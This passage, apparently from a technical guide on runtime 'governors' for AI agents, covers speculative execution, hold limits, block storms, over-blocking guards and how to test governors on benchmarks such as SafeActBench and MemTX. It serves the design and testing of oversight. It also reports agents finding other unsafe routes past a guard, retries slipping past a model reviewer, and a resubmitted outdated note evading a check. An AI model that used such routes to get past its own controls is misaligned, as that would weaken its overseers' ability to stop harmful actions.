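The gains depend on training the small model on the main model's past actions. Before training, it matched Qwen3-32B on 2 to 25% of decisions, and LEAP saved almost no time. After training, it matched on 64 to 75%. But a small model trained on TaskBench matched the main model on only 23% of OpenAGI decisions, so a company would have to train one for each kind of work. The company can do this training while the agent runs, since every committed action is a new training example. On OpenAGI, the match rate reached 53% after 25 tasks and 74% after 250.

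A more accurate guesser can save less time. Xu and colleagues also had the main model guess its own actions with its reasoning switched off. On OpenAGI, its guesses were right slightly more often than the small model's, but each took several times as long, and the speed-up fell to 1.16.

### Extra computation and slow tools

On τ²-bench, LEAP sent the main model 789 requests for work that took 559 steps without speculation. It generated only 16% more text, because it cancelled many checks early. Speculation is worthwhile if a customer is waiting, but not if the company's processors are already busy, because the extra requests then delay other tasks.

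LEAP reduces the time the model spends thinking, but not the time spent waiting for slow tools. The tools for the guessed actions run before the main model starts checking, so the round has to wait for them. In a test that added five seconds to every tool call, the speed-up fell from 1.58 to 1.20 on τ²-bench and from 1.20 to 1.02 on BFCL. A governor that takes several seconds over each action would probably have a similar effect if the small model had to wait for the governor's decision before guessing again.

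### Guessing the reply to a pending call

*Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for an agent to start its next step while the current one is still pending. A fast model guesses the reply to the pending call, and the agent launches whatever call that reply would lead to. If the guess is correct, the next call has already started when the real reply arrives. The framework treats a person's answer as another slow call, so in principle it covers a manager's approval, although the experiments don't test one.

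In chess between two copies of GPT-5, the waiting player guessed three moves its opponent might make and prepared an answer to each. One of the three was correct 54.7% of the time, and games took 19.5% less time on average over five runs. In simulated conversations with shoppers, the system correctly predicted 22 to 38% of the tool calls needed for the next request. On questions that required several Wikipedia searches, it predicted up to 46%. The last two results measure accuracy, not time saved.

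Looking one step ahead can't save more than half the time, even with perfect and instant guesses, because the agent makes no new guess during a step it has already started early. If a share *p* of guesses is correct, the saving over a long task is at most *p*/(1 + *p*). At 54.7% accuracy the limit is 35%, and the saving in the chess games was smaller because guessing took time. By the paper's cost formula, the extra computation for three different guesses per step at this accuracy would make the task cost between two and three times as much. Pursuing only the guesses that a predictor rated more than 50% likely to be correct saved more time and added less cost than always pursuing one or two.

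### Running slow tools in copies

*AOSpec* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses tasks in which tools take most of the time. It found that 17% of calls by command-line agents lasted at least a second, and that these calls accounted for 97% of all tool time. A system that correctly predicted only the other 83% of calls would therefore save at most 3% of tool time.

AOSpec guesses a slow action several steps ahead and starts it in a separate copy of the files. It uses the result only if the agent later requests exactly that action and the original files haven't changed since the copy was made. The same check for any change caused many needless stops on busy databases, but few others change the files in a private workspace. AOSpec also guesses what a running tool will return so the model can continue, and keeps the continuation only if the real output is identical to the guess.

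The agent doesn't have to predict the steps in between, which helps because long chains of guesses usually fail. Predictions of a single action were right 20.9% of the time, and chains of five were completely right 1.2% of the time. If guesses were independent, as in the formula for LEAP, a chain of five would succeed 0.04% of the time (0.209<sup>5</sup>). Correct guesses evidently cluster, probably because some stretches of work are routine.

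AOSpec cut total time by 11.8 to 32.5%, with the largest savings for the fastest models. These results come from replaying recorded runs with calculated model speeds, not from live agents. In the same replay, guessing only the next action, as Ye and colleagues do, saved almost no time, because the model's thinking is too short to overlap with much of a long tool call.

### Actions that can't run in a copy

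All these methods need an environment that software can copy. A project folder is easy to copy, but a bank, a supplier's ordering system or a customer's inbox isn't. AOSpec copies only files, not other inputs or effects. If a provisional step reads a price from a website, the version check won't detect that the price has changed. An agent could use a simulated supplier, but the result would be a guess.

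*Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) permits an early step only if it has no side effects, if repeating it with corrected input overwrites the mistake, or if a buffer holds its outward effect until the check passes. Sending an email or charging a card with immediate effect meets none of these conditions, so the agent must not do either early, however large the expected saving. It may still draft the email in advance.

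*SPECMEM* (Song, Zhao et al., 2026) does this for tool calls in general. The system drafts a call from similar past ones, and the main model checks the draft up to 1.74 times as fast as it could write the call from scratch. The system drafts calls with irreversible effects the same way but doesn't run them until the check is complete. A high similarity score isn't enough to skip this wait, because an outdated call can score as high as the correct one. The system does run an action early if a later one can compensate for it, but the compensation may fail.

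### Reads that outsiders can see

Searching early gives the search company information about the user, even though reading changes nothing. *Ghost Tool Calls* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks about the penalty for ending a lease early. An agent working ahead also searches for available apartments and loan rates. It never uses those results, but the companies that received the requests may infer that the user has money problems, and they still have their logs after the agent discards its copy.

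In the paper's tests, agents abandoned 82 to 89% of their early calls. On 30 hand-written tasks, an observer model that saw only the outgoing requests identified the user's hidden concern in 97% of cases, compared with 44% when the agent made no early calls. Allowing only read-only tools did not change the 97% rate. Rewriting sensitive searches in general terms before sending them lowered it to 53%, and using a local substitute lowered it to 42%. When a model planned the searches instead of following a fixed plan, the observer succeeded in 49% of cases with unrestricted early calls and in at most 4% with either rewriting or a local substitute.

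An agent can therefore read the shop's own records early with little risk, but it should delay or rewrite sensitive requests to outsiders. If it delays a request, it loses the time it would have saved by sending it early.

### Starting, overlapping and grouping checks

A governor can also save time without letting the agent run ahead, by starting checks before the agent proposes anything. In the shopping tests by Ye and colleagues, the fast models needed two to three seconds to guess the next request, while a shopper takes about 30 seconds to type one. A governor could use the remaining time to find out whether the jacket qualifies for a return. If the guess is wrong, it has wasted one database query. Even if the guess is right, the governor still has to repeat the quick checks at release.

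Independent checks can also run at the same time. Ye and colleagues cite work by Nightingale and colleagues (2008) that used speculation to run security checks in parallel. More recently, LEAP reports that running up to four checks by a model at once increased the time per token by only 1 to 4%. With six checks, the wait grew because only four could run at once and the rest had to queue.

Cancelling checks that no longer matter also saves time. An early version of LEAP waited for every answer, even after a mismatch had made the later ones irrelevant. On τ²-bench, this waiting took 552 of 4,882 seconds, and cancelling the irrelevant checks raised the speed-up from 1.41× to 1.58×. A governor can likewise cancel the remaining checks when one required condition fails, since they can no longer justify a release. When a condition passes, the governor still has to wait for the others, because any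 of them might fail.

There is less evidence on grouping approvals, but arithmetic suggests when it helps. Suppose a reviewer needs 20 seconds to turn to a request and 30 seconds to judge each action. Ten separate requests take her 500 seconds, while one request with ten actions takes 320. But if actions arrive five minutes apart and the governor waits until it has ten, the first waits 45 minutes before she sees it. The governor should therefore group whatever is in the queue when she becomes free, without holding actions back to fill a group.

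Grouping works best for actions that need the same judgement, such as ten refunds with matching scans. With a single "approve all" button, the reviewer could miss one wrong refund among nine sound ones, so she needs to be able to reject each action separately. Provisional work can also make larger groups easier to judge, because the reviewer sees finished changes, as in GitLab's proposal. For the library upgrade, she could look at the test results and decide once.

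## Handling missing evidence and repeated holds

Some evidence never arrives. If the carrier loses the parcel with the torn jacket, the warehouse will never scan it, and a governor that can only wait will hold the $180 refund forever. Developers therefore set a hold limit, the number of holds or length of time after which the governor must do something else.

### Responses at the hold limit

| Response | Suits | What it gives up |
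|---|---|---|
| Release the action and record the gap | Reversible actions, such as code edits | Some wrong releases |
| Refuse | Irreversible actions that do little harm if they never happen | Sound actions whose evidence got lost |
| Pass to a person | Costly or unusual actions that somebody can investigate | The person's time, and a further wait |
| Let the proposal expire | Actions tied to a moment, such as an order at a quoted price | The action, unless the agent proposes it again |
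| Take a safe default | Tasks with a smaller or reversible substitute | Part of the benefit |

A governor should refuse an action only after somebody has looked for the missing evidence. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) presents a benchmark that requires tool-using agents to keep investigating while relevant evidence is obtainable, then stop without acting if a necessary condition is still unresolved. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a filter that refuses much sooner. It is meant to stop coding agents from leaking confidential data, and it blocks a prompt if its classifier doesn't return a result within ten seconds, because a leak is permanent and a false alarm only inconveniences a developer.

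Unlike a refusal, an expired hold implies no judgment about the action, so the agent can propose the action again with fresh facts. In *Faramesh* (2026), a control layer for agents, a hold can end through a timeout, a person's decision or new information. A person's approval updates the record, and the system then evaluates the action again instead of running it immediately.

A person who reviews an escalated case needs its history. In the *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) design, when an agent runs out of retries, the guardrail permanently blocks the call and sends a person the full record of the task, including all the feedback the agent received. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) sets a deadline for the reviewer. The governor then needs a default response if the reviewer misses the deadline, and for a payment it should normally be to refuse.

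Safe defaults depend on the task. *CAGE-1* (2026) lists narrowing the action, quarantining it, and marking an output as having no effect. For the lost parcel, the shop could ask the carrier to trace it and, in the meantime, refund only the return postage.

### When silence is evidence

A missing scan means little on Monday, because no parcel could have arrived yet, but after ten days it counts against the refund. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the warehouse scans 95% of honest customers' parcels within ten days, but only 10% when the refund is wrong. A missing scan after ten days is then 18 times as likely for a wrong refund as for a sound one (0.90/0.05). If 2% of all refunds are wrong, about 27% of those still without a scan are wrong.

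In the earlier example, a wrong refund costs $200 and refusing a sound one costs $10. At those costs, releasing a refund after ten days without a scan loses $54 on average, while refusing it loses about $7. On Monday, releasing it was cheaper. So the governor's best choice when a hold reaches its time limit can be the opposite of the one it would have made if it had to decide immediately.

This reasoning works only if the warehouse log is running. If the scanner has been broken for a week, a missing scan is equally likely for everyone, so the estimate should stay at 2%. A governor should therefore record "the log contains no scan" and "the log was unavailable" as different results, and extend the hold in the second case.

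### Release after three holds, or never

ECLoop releases a code edit after three holds and logs the missing evidence. Xu and colleagues call this an audited fallback. It means the agent can always finish its repair, but ECLoop cannot guarantee that evidence supports every edit. That is acceptable for code in version control, where a developer can still review or reverse the edit.

The same rule would be useless for refunds, because an agent could propose the jacket refund four times on Monday morning and the governor would approve the fourth attempt with no new evidence.

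In an example from *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026), an AI insurance agent proposes to bind a policy, which would commit the insurer to $8.2 million of exposure. A senior underwriter has approved it after reviewing three exceptions, but an inspector then reports a fourth. The earlier approval no longer counts, and the system withholds the binding until the conditions are met, however many times the agent tries. If nobody resolves the exception, the policy may never be bound and the client may stay uninsured. A system like this still needs a way to end the wait, such as refusing the action or calling an underwriter.

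One governor can use both rules. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that checks an agent's calls against a written procedure, such as a company's travel rules. The shield never releases a call that breaks the procedure. It also stops the agent from ending a task with duties outstanding, but in one benchmark it lifts that block after 25 calls, so the agent can then stop without finishing but still can't make a forbidden booking.

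According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode returns to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in total across the session. If no user is present, Anthropic's original design ends the process.

A limit on attempts matters because a model reviewer that blocks an action once may approve it on a later attempt. Auto mode's reviewer missed 17% of overeager actions in Anthropic's test. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³). The true figure is probably lower, because the reviewer will tend to judge similar requests alike.

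### How a governor traps an agent

Three blocks in a row can also mean that the reviewer keeps making the same mistake. Anand and colleagues recorded such a case with DynaGuard, a model that judges tool calls. The agent, running on Gemma 4, had to book an economy flight. The airline's rules required the user to confirm before the agent changed the booking database, but DynaGuard applied this rule to everything, including flight searches. It blocked 50 calls in a row. The agent repeated the same three lookups until it reached the step limit, without booking a flight or ending the task.

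DynaGuard's input included the calls that had run but not the ones it had blocked, so nothing in that input showed that it was repeating itself. The agent received an explanation but was not told what it was permitted to do next.

Rules can cause the same problem. In another task, the user wanted business class on a flight too short to qualify. A rule-based guard called AgentSpec correctly blocked the request in 13 of 20 runs but didn't suggest economy, and five runs ended with no booking.

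MENTOR names a specific call that the agent may make next. In a test on software-operations tasks, Gemma 4 followed the procedure in all five runs on 51% of tasks without a guard, 28% with DynaGuard and 72% with MENTOR. Anand and colleagues attribute much of the difference to this advice, but MENTOR also checks more kinds of rule than the others, so the comparison doesn't isolate the advice's effect. Such advice works only when a useful call exists. On Monday, nothing the refund agent does can produce a scan, so the best advice is to tell the customer about the wait and move on.

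In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) review a study in which a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. The agents had found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues caution that this finding comes from one study and needs replication.

A governor can cause an action to fail and then block the agent from retrying it. Suppose a governor blocks repeats of failed actions to stop an agent from looping, and its own interference makes a sound action fail. It records the failure as the agent's mistake and blocks the retry as a repetition. Each further retry uses up a step, until the agent has none left.

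### Ziegler's file-recovery experiment

Ziegler (2026) built this trap in *When the Governor Becomes the Disturbance* to measure its effects. An agent has to find a file and summarise it, but its instructions contain a wrong file name, folder or extension. The agent can read files, list folders or give a final answer. The governor monitors it for failures and repetition, steers it towards inspecting the folders, and blocks some actions.

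The governor's intensity *g* depends on the state of the task. It is 0 when all is normal, 0.75 after a failed call, 0.85 during recovery, 0.95 when the agent is stuck and 0.99 once it has found the file. Whenever the intensity rises, the experiment may make a tool call fail, with probability

*p*<sub>induced</sub> = min(1, α × (Δ*g*⁺)²).

Here Δ*g*⁺ is the increase in intensity since the previous step, or zero if it fell, and α sets how much damage the governor's tightening does. The jump from 0 to 0.75 gives a 56% chance of failure at α = 1 and certain failure at α = 2. A rise from 0.75 to 0.85 gives only a 2% chance at α = 2, so nearly all the damage comes from the governor's initial reaction.

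An invented file shows how the trap closes at α = 2:

1. The agent tries to read `reports/budget.txt`, as instructed. The file isn't there, and the governor's intensity jumps to 0.75.
2. The agent sensibly asks to list the folders. The experiment replaces the result with a made-up temporary error.
3. The governor records the listing as a failed attempt.
4. The agent tries the listing again, and the governor blocks it as a repetition. The block adds no new tool result, so the governor can block the next attempt for the same reason.

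Ziegler calls a long run of these blocks a block storm. Her remedy is a backoff rule that makes the governor step aside when its own interference seems to be causing failures. It keeps a running rate *r* of imposed failures, updated after each tool call that runs:

*r*<sub>new</sub> = 0.7 *r*<sub>old</sub> + 0.3 if the experiment imposed a failure, and 0.7 *r*<sub>old</sub> otherwise.

At each step, the governor applies its controls with probability

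*p*<sub>apply</sub> = 1 − min(1, *k* × *r*),

where *k* sets the strength of the backoff. After one imposed failure, *r* is 0.3. With *k* = 3, the governor then applies its controls only 10% of the time, so the agent can probably repeat the listing. After two normal tool calls the figure is back up to 56%. Blocked actions don't change *r*, so the governor remains likely to step aside until a tool has run.

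### What happened with Gemini and with scripted agents

Ziegler tested four versions of the governor at three levels of α. For each of the 12 combinations, Gemini 2.5 Flash ran six tasks eight times each, giving 48 episodes per combination and 576 in total.

| | No backoff | *k* = 1.5 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success at α = 0 | 83% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Success at α = 1 | 58% | 75% | 77% | 77% |
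| Success at α = 2 | 33% | 50% | 75% | 71% |
| Blocks per episode at α = 2 | 7.6 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Without backoff, success fell from 83% to 33% as the imposed cost rose, and the agent gave any answer in only 35% of episodes at α = 2. Intermediate backoff brought success back to 75%. The difference between *k* = 3 and *k* = 6 is two episodes out of 48, which is too small to establish which is better.

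The averages combine tasks with very different results. On three of the six, the agent succeeded in 1 of 24 episodes without backoff and 23 of 24 with *k* = 3. On another task, successes fell from eight of eight to five of eight, although the governor blocked less. A fifth task had no successes in any condition, possibly because the scoring required an exact string. That task alone limits the average success rate to at most 83%.

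A much larger test used scripted agents, which choose actions at random from fixed, weighted options. Each figure below covers 16,000 runs. The "persistent" agent keeps retrying failed actions, and the "impulsive" one chooses more erratically.

| Condition | Persistent agent | Impulsive agent |
|---|---|---|
| No governor | 31% | 9% |
| Governor, no imposed failures | 88% | 51% |
| Governor, α = 2, no backoff | 19% | 11% |
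| Governor, α = 2, with backoff | 40% | 10% |
| Governor, α = 2, active at random about as often as with backoff | 30% | 8% |

The governor helped the persistent agent a great deal when its interventions did no damage, but when they did, the agent did worse than with no governor. Backoff beat a governor that was active about as often but at random, so the timing of the pauses mattered as well as their number. Backoff still recovered less than a third of the lost success, and it didn't help the impulsive agent, which performs badly whenever the governor is inactive.

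The result was nearly the same when each affected action ran with a corrupted file path, so that the tool returned a real error. The persistent agent's success fell from 88% to 19%, whereas it fell to 18% with made-up errors.

### How far the experiment applies

Ziegler, an independent researcher working alone, imposed the failures herself. The experiment therefore measures what happens if a governor's tightening breaks tool calls, not how often this happens with a real governor. The experiment also labelled each imposed failure, which gave the backoff rule an unrealistic advantage. A real governor would have to determine whether it had caused an error or the tool had failed on its own.

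The Gemini evidence is also narrow. It covers one superseded model and six similar tasks, which Ziegler selected after a pilot because they were likely to trigger the governor. The Gemini tests included no run without a governor, so only the scripted agents show that a governor can be worse than none.

A simpler remedy might work as well as backoff. The governor could allow one or two retries after a temporary error, or discard old failures after a few steps. Ziegler named both as important comparisons but didn't test them.

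The experiment still shows a fault that developers can look for in their own logs. In Ziegler's system, a block doesn't count as a failed attempt, so only an outside error can set off the trap. A governor that logged its own holds as failures could set off the trap without one. If it held the jacket refund on Monday and the agent proposed it again on Thursday, the governor could reject the second proposal as a repetition even though the scan had arrived. Developers can prevent this by logging holds, tool errors and mistaken actions separately, and by treating a proposal as a repetition only if the evidence is also unchanged.

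### Why predicting failure may not prevent it

Better detection of bad actions wouldn't necessarily help either. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic model to predict whether an agent was heading for failure. Given one failing case and one successful case, the critic rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. When it estimated the chance of failure at more than 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or kept the action and added a warning.

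On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the interventions never raised average success. One model's success rate, MiniMax-M2.1's, fell from 64% to about 38% when the system undid its actions. Another model, GLM-4.7, stayed at around 70%.

The explanation is that an intervention can rescue a failing run but can also disrupt a good one. Write *p* for the share of tasks the agent fails on its own, *r* for the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and *d* for the share of successes that it ruins. Success changes by

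*p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*,

so intervention helps only when *p* > *d*/(*r* + *d*). For MiniMax-M2.1, *d* was 7.3 times *r*, which puts the threshold at 88%. The model failed only 36% of the questions, so it had far more to lose than to gain.

The condition also correctly predicted that intervention would help slightly on ALFWorld, a simulated household in which agents usually fail. A 50-task pilot with Qwen-3-8B gave *r* ≈ 12% and *d* ≈ 56%, for a threshold of about 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, which is above that threshold, and in the full test of 202 tasks the best method added 2.8 percentage points.

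A more accurate critic would have changed little. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that intervening only in HotPotQA runs that were going to fail would add just 4 to 8 points. Qwen-3-8B succeeded 49% of the time with random interventions at the critic's rate, compared with 51% with the critic and 57% alone. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent often already had the right answer and abandoned it. Longer explanations helped Qwen-3-8B a little but reduced MiniMax-M2.1's success from 37% to 25%.

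With GPT-5-mini in mini-swe-agent, ECLoop rescued 68 of 219 failures (31%) and lost 9 of 281 successes (3%). The same formula gives a threshold of only about 9%, well below the 44% of tasks the agent failed alone. These results probably differ from the critic's partly because ECLoop shows the agent exactly which code it hasn't read, whereas the critic only signals that something is probably wrong.

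The comparison is imperfect because undoing an action or adding a warning isn't the same as holding the action. The formula also counts only completed tasks, so a governor that prevents a few disastrous payments may be worth having even if it lowers the success rate. The shop could measure any drop by running a short pilot with and without the governor.

### Signs of a trapped agent

Repeated holds on one target are the earliest sign that an agent is stuck. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a loop detector that looks for the same call with the same arguments within a set number of steps. That window has to be wide enough to catch loops made up of several different calls. The agent under DynaGuard, for example, alternated between three lookups, so a check for identical consecutive calls would have missed the loop. Counting holds by target and reason catches more cases.

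If many holds come from the same few tools or rules, reviewers know where to look first, but they can't assume those holds are wrong. *POLAR* (2026) reports an audit of 1,745 blocks that were clustered on a few tools, with 48% coming from a single rule on external side effects. Nobody had labelled the blocks as harmful or harmless, so someone would have to read a sample to find the false holds.

A rise in steps per task is another sign, especially if the extra steps are blocked proposals. An average across all tasks can hide the problem, so a developer should compare steps separately for each kind of task. Ziegler's mean of 7.6 blocks per episode, for example, combined three tasks with 11 to 13 blocks each and three with far fewer.

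Unanswered tasks are the clearest sign, but they appear last. A governor's log should separate runs that hit the step limit from runs in which the agent stopped and explained what was missing. The developer should trace each run that hit the step limit back to its first hold. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a guard that denied patient registration in every harmless medical test case. Most later calls then failed because the patient didn't exist. The analysis counted these failures as separate violations, although one early denial had caused them.

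## Testing for missed harm and needless delay

A governor can do harm by releasing a wrong action or by stopping a sound one, so a test has to count both. In the invented shop, the agent proposes 1,000 refunds a day, of which 20 are wrong. The shop's check catches 80% of the wrong refunds and rejects 3% of the others.

| Governor | Wrong refunds released | Sound refunds stopped | Sound refunds paid |
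|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 980 |
| Evidence check | 4 | 29 | 951 |
| Blocks everything | 0 | 980 | 0 |

If a test counts only wrong releases, the governor that blocks everything gets a perfect score, and so would one that had lost its connection to the payment service.

### What to measure

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Wrong releases | Wrong actions released ÷ wrong actions proposed |
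| False holds | Sound actions held or refused ÷ sound actions proposed |
| Completed tasks | Tasks finished correctly ÷ tasks started |
| Added time | Time with the governor minus time without it, at the median and the 95th percentile |
| Steps and tokens | Total over all tasks ÷ tasks completed |
| Money | Model bills, reviewers' wages, losses from wrong releases, and the cost of stopping sound actions |

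The 95th percentile is the value that only the slowest 5% of tasks exceed. Suppose a governor releases 90% of refunds immediately and holds the rest for three days. The median added time is zero, but the 95th percentile is three days. A task that never finishes should count as slower than all the others, because leaving it out would make the governor look faster. Dividing total tokens by completed tasks similarly helps keep runs that fail early, and so use few tokens, from making the governor look more efficient.

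The tester also has to decide what counts as sound. Holding the torn-jacket refund on Monday follows the rule even though the customer is honest, so the three-day wait for Thursday's scan counts as added time. If the governor still holds the refund after the scan, the tester records a false hold.

A full test could have five stages:

1. **Write cases.** Include wrong actions, sound ones, and actions whose evidence is missing, late or contradictory.
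2. **Compare versions.** Run every case several times with the governor, without it, and with altered versions of it.
3. **Record only.** Let the governor log its decisions on real traffic without enforcing them.
4. **Enforce on a share.** Let it hold actions in a random share of tasks.
5. **Keep auditing.** Have people check samples of both released and held actions.

### SafeActBench's settings and evidence ledger

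SafeActBench, the benchmark in *From Evidence to Action*, tests whether agents gather enough evidence before they act. It has 656 cases from six areas, including customer service, finance and healthcare. One of its five settings is static, and the agent works with simulated tools in the other four.

| Setting | Cases | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| Static judgement | 86 | Choose "allow", "block" or "defer" for a given action |
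| Investigated non-action | 175 | Gather the relevant evidence, then decline to act |
| Single action | 131 | Gather the required evidence, then take one correct action |
| Linear workflow | 132 | Take several actions in a fixed order, using the real results of earlier ones |
| Branching workflow | 132 | Take several actions in any order that respects their dependencies |

Requiring investigated non-action prevents an agent from scoring well by refusing everything. In one case, a customer wants a backdated subscription refund, but no proof of cancellation exists. The agent must search for the cancellation record and check the refund conditions before it declines. An agent that refuses immediately fails, even though it paid no refund.

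The evidence ledger links each fact to the tool call that returned it and the record it describes. For example, an agent might read that charge C1 was $49.99, then refund charge C2 for the same amount. The amount may be correct, but the ledger contains no evidence about C2, so the agent fails the case. An action is supported only if the agent established every fact it requires before acting. Ordinary code checks this against a list of required facts that the agent can't see, so no language model has to judge the result.

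The scoring code needs testing too. Reviewers checked 300 of its judgements and disagreed with three of the 150 that accepted an action and two of the 150 that rejected one. An earlier version had rejected four valid runs because it mishandled dates, an error the team found by testing other ways of obtaining the same evidence.

### Where agents fail on SafeActBench

The researchers ran each of five models in two agent programs, three times per case. The table gives the percentage of cases each model passed in the program associated with its developer.

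| Model | Static judgement | Non-action | Single action | Linear workflow | Branching workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.7 | 63.4 | 60.3 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.5 | 65.7 | 52.7 | 58.3 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 96.5 | 49.1 | 61.1 | 65.2 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 91.9 | 72.6 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 53.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.7 | 34.3 | 32.1 | 12.1 | 34.1 |

The models judged proposed actions well but did much worse when they had to find the evidence and carry out the action themselves. A test that only asks a model to approve or reject written proposals is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave as an agent.

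Across all ten combinations of model and program, about 85% of the failures on single-action tasks came from acting before the evidence was complete. Another 11% came from never acting, mostly in one of the GLM-5.2 combinations, and 4% came from taking a wrong action after the agent had sufficient evidence. On the non-action tasks, about 84% of failures came from stopping before the investigation was complete.

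These results suggest a hold could help a great deal. Once the evidence was complete, agents succeeded on 93 to 100% of single-action tasks in nine of the ten combinations. If a governor made Claude Opus 5 finish every investigation, and it then succeeded as often as it did on the tasks it already investigated fully, its score would rise from 60% to about 98%. That is a best case, because the agent may not respond well to a hold and those tasks may be easier than the rest.

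Many failures would also do no harm. An agent can issue a refund that was due and still fail because it skipped a required check. In the subscription case, Claude Opus 5 made both required checks and paid nothing, but failed because it answered "block" instead of "defer".

In a further experiment, the researchers removed one decisive record from each of 43 single-action cases. Three agents still acted in 47 to 53% of runs. In 65 of the 66 runs with an action, the agent had queried the tool that should have returned the record. A governor that checks only whether the agent made the query would release the actions in those 65 runs, so its test cases should include queries that return nothing.

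The paper also reports on a layer that makes agents state their open questions and cite evidence before submitting an action. With GPT-5.6 Sol, success on single actions rose from 52.7% to 74.0%, but success on branching workflows fell from 64.4% to 32.6%, and 11% of all runs didn't finish. Testing only single actions would have missed the drop on branching workflows.

### MemTX's safety and usefulness scores

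In *MemTX*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a governor for agents that share a memory. One agent might write an unconfirmed note that order 841 qualifies for a refund, and another might then pay it. MemTX checks a note's source, validity and conflicts before confirming it, and blocks irreversible actions while new notes are still unconfirmed. The main test has 60 traps and 30 controls. The controls contain legitimate tasks, so a governor that blocks everything would fail them.

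The results below are for agents running on GPT-5.5. Cordon and TOKI are the team's own versions of published systems.

| Method | Episodes with harm, of 24 | Legitimate actions allowed | Tasks solved | Tokens per case | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemTX | 0 | 93.3% | 75.6% | 12,792 | 26.4 |
| Cordon with cascading revocation added | 6 | 93.3% | 77.8% | 12,247 | 23.7 |
| Cordon | 12 | 94.4% | 62.2% | 12,457 | 29.7 |
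| TOKI | 12 | 93.3% | 57.8% | 12,954 | 27.0 |

MemTX prevented all the harm in a separate set of 24 refund episodes. In the 90 main cases, it allowed as many legitimate actions as the closest alternative, while using 4% more tokens and 11% more time. The reported times are single figures without percentiles, so a few very long waits could go unnoticed.

In most cases making up the missing 6.7% of legitimate actions, the agent probably never made the required call. TOKI has the same figure even though it doesn't block actions, so the 6.7% is probably not MemTX's rate of false holds.

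These runs used the weaker of MemTX's two action rules. The stricter rule hides notes that haven't passed full confirmation and allows an irreversible action only if at least one note has passed. When Li and colleagues applied the stricter rule to every transaction and started with no fully confirmed notes in memory, GPT-5.5's success on a harder set of 56 cases fell from 92.9% to 62.5%. Success stayed at 92.9% when the memory started with confirmed notes. Tests of a governor should therefore include the first days of use, when few records exist.

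The harder set also exposed a way around the governor. MemTX rejected an outdated note, but when the agent resubmitted it in a new transaction, the check no longer flagged it as late. A test that ended at the first rejection would have counted the case as a success.

### Comparison runs

A tester needs at least three comparisons to find out whether a governor's evidence check is what helps:

- **No governor.** This gives the agent's own rates of mistakes and completed tasks, along with the time each task takes.
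- **The same governor without its evidence check.** This keeps the advice and prompts but removes the hold. Xu and colleagues ran this comparison for ECLoop, which solved fewer tasks without the hold.
- **A fixed governor that intervenes equally often.** This version ignores the evidence. If it does as well as the real one, the benefit may come from making the agent pause. With Ziegler's persistent scripted agent, the backoff rule beat such a governor.

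The tester builds the fixed version by recording how often the real governor holds each type of action and for how long, then holding the same share of each type at random for similar times. This comparison should be run in a simulation, because random holds on real payments would delay customers for no reason.

If removing a check makes no difference, the test may lack the cases that need it. Removing MemTX's action gate had no visible effect on the main cases, but on the harder set, MemTX without the gate failed every trap in which an agent acts after an outdated write. There were only four of these traps, so the result needs to be confirmed on a larger set.

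All versions should run on the same cases at about the same time. MemTX's success rate with one model varied by up to 3.3 percentage points between sessions, although the set-up had not changed.

In paired runs, the useful cases are those that only one version solves. On the harder set with GPT-5.5, MemTX solved nine cases that its closest rival failed, and the rival solved none that MemTX failed. If the two were equally good, each of the nine would be a coin toss, and the chance of all nine going the same way would be 2 × 0.5<sup>9</sup>, or 0.4%. For a result of five to none, the chance would be 6%, too high to rule out luck.

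### Record-only trials

In record-only mode, the governor receives every real proposal and logs whether it would release, hold or refuse it, but the action goes ahead as usual. This suits an agent that is already in use, because the trial doesn't add delay or remove protection. A new agent's actions should still go through whatever control the shop already has, such as a clerk's approval.

After two weeks, the shop would know how many refunds the governor would have held each day, which rules caused the holds and how long the checks took. It could also compare the time of each hold with the time of the warehouse scan to see how long the customer would have waited. Employees could read a sample of the holds to find false ones and a sample of the releases to find missed errors.

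The trial can't show how the agent would react to a hold, because it doesn't hold any actions. The agent might wait, propose the refund again, offer store credit instead, or get stuck. DynaGuard's 50 consecutive blocks, for example, began with one mistaken block. In record-only mode, the airline agent would have carried on, and the log would have contained a few false holds in an otherwise normal run.

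Later entries for the same task are also unreliable. If the agent pays a customer and then emails her that the money is on its way, the governor may log a hold for the email as well. If the payment had really been held, the agent might never have written that email. Only the first hold in each task comes from a situation that would have occurred with real holds. Waghmare and Sufi's count of approval requests has the same weakness, since it comes from replayed runs.

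The shop can learn about these reactions by enforcing holds for a random 5% of customers and comparing them with the rest. It should randomize by customer rather than by action, so that one task doesn't mix both conditions. The trial will still underestimate the wait for a human reviewer because it sends the reviewer fewer requests. In the earlier queue example, the mean time would fall from 20 minutes at 27 requests an hour to about two minutes at 5% of that traffic.

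### What no failures in 500 trials can prove

A governor that makes no mistakes in a test may still make them in use. Write *p* for its true failure rate. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>.

For 500 trials, the bound is about 0.6%. At that rate, 10,000 actions a day would include about 60 failures. Medical researchers approximate the bound as 3/*n*, a shortcut called the rule of three.

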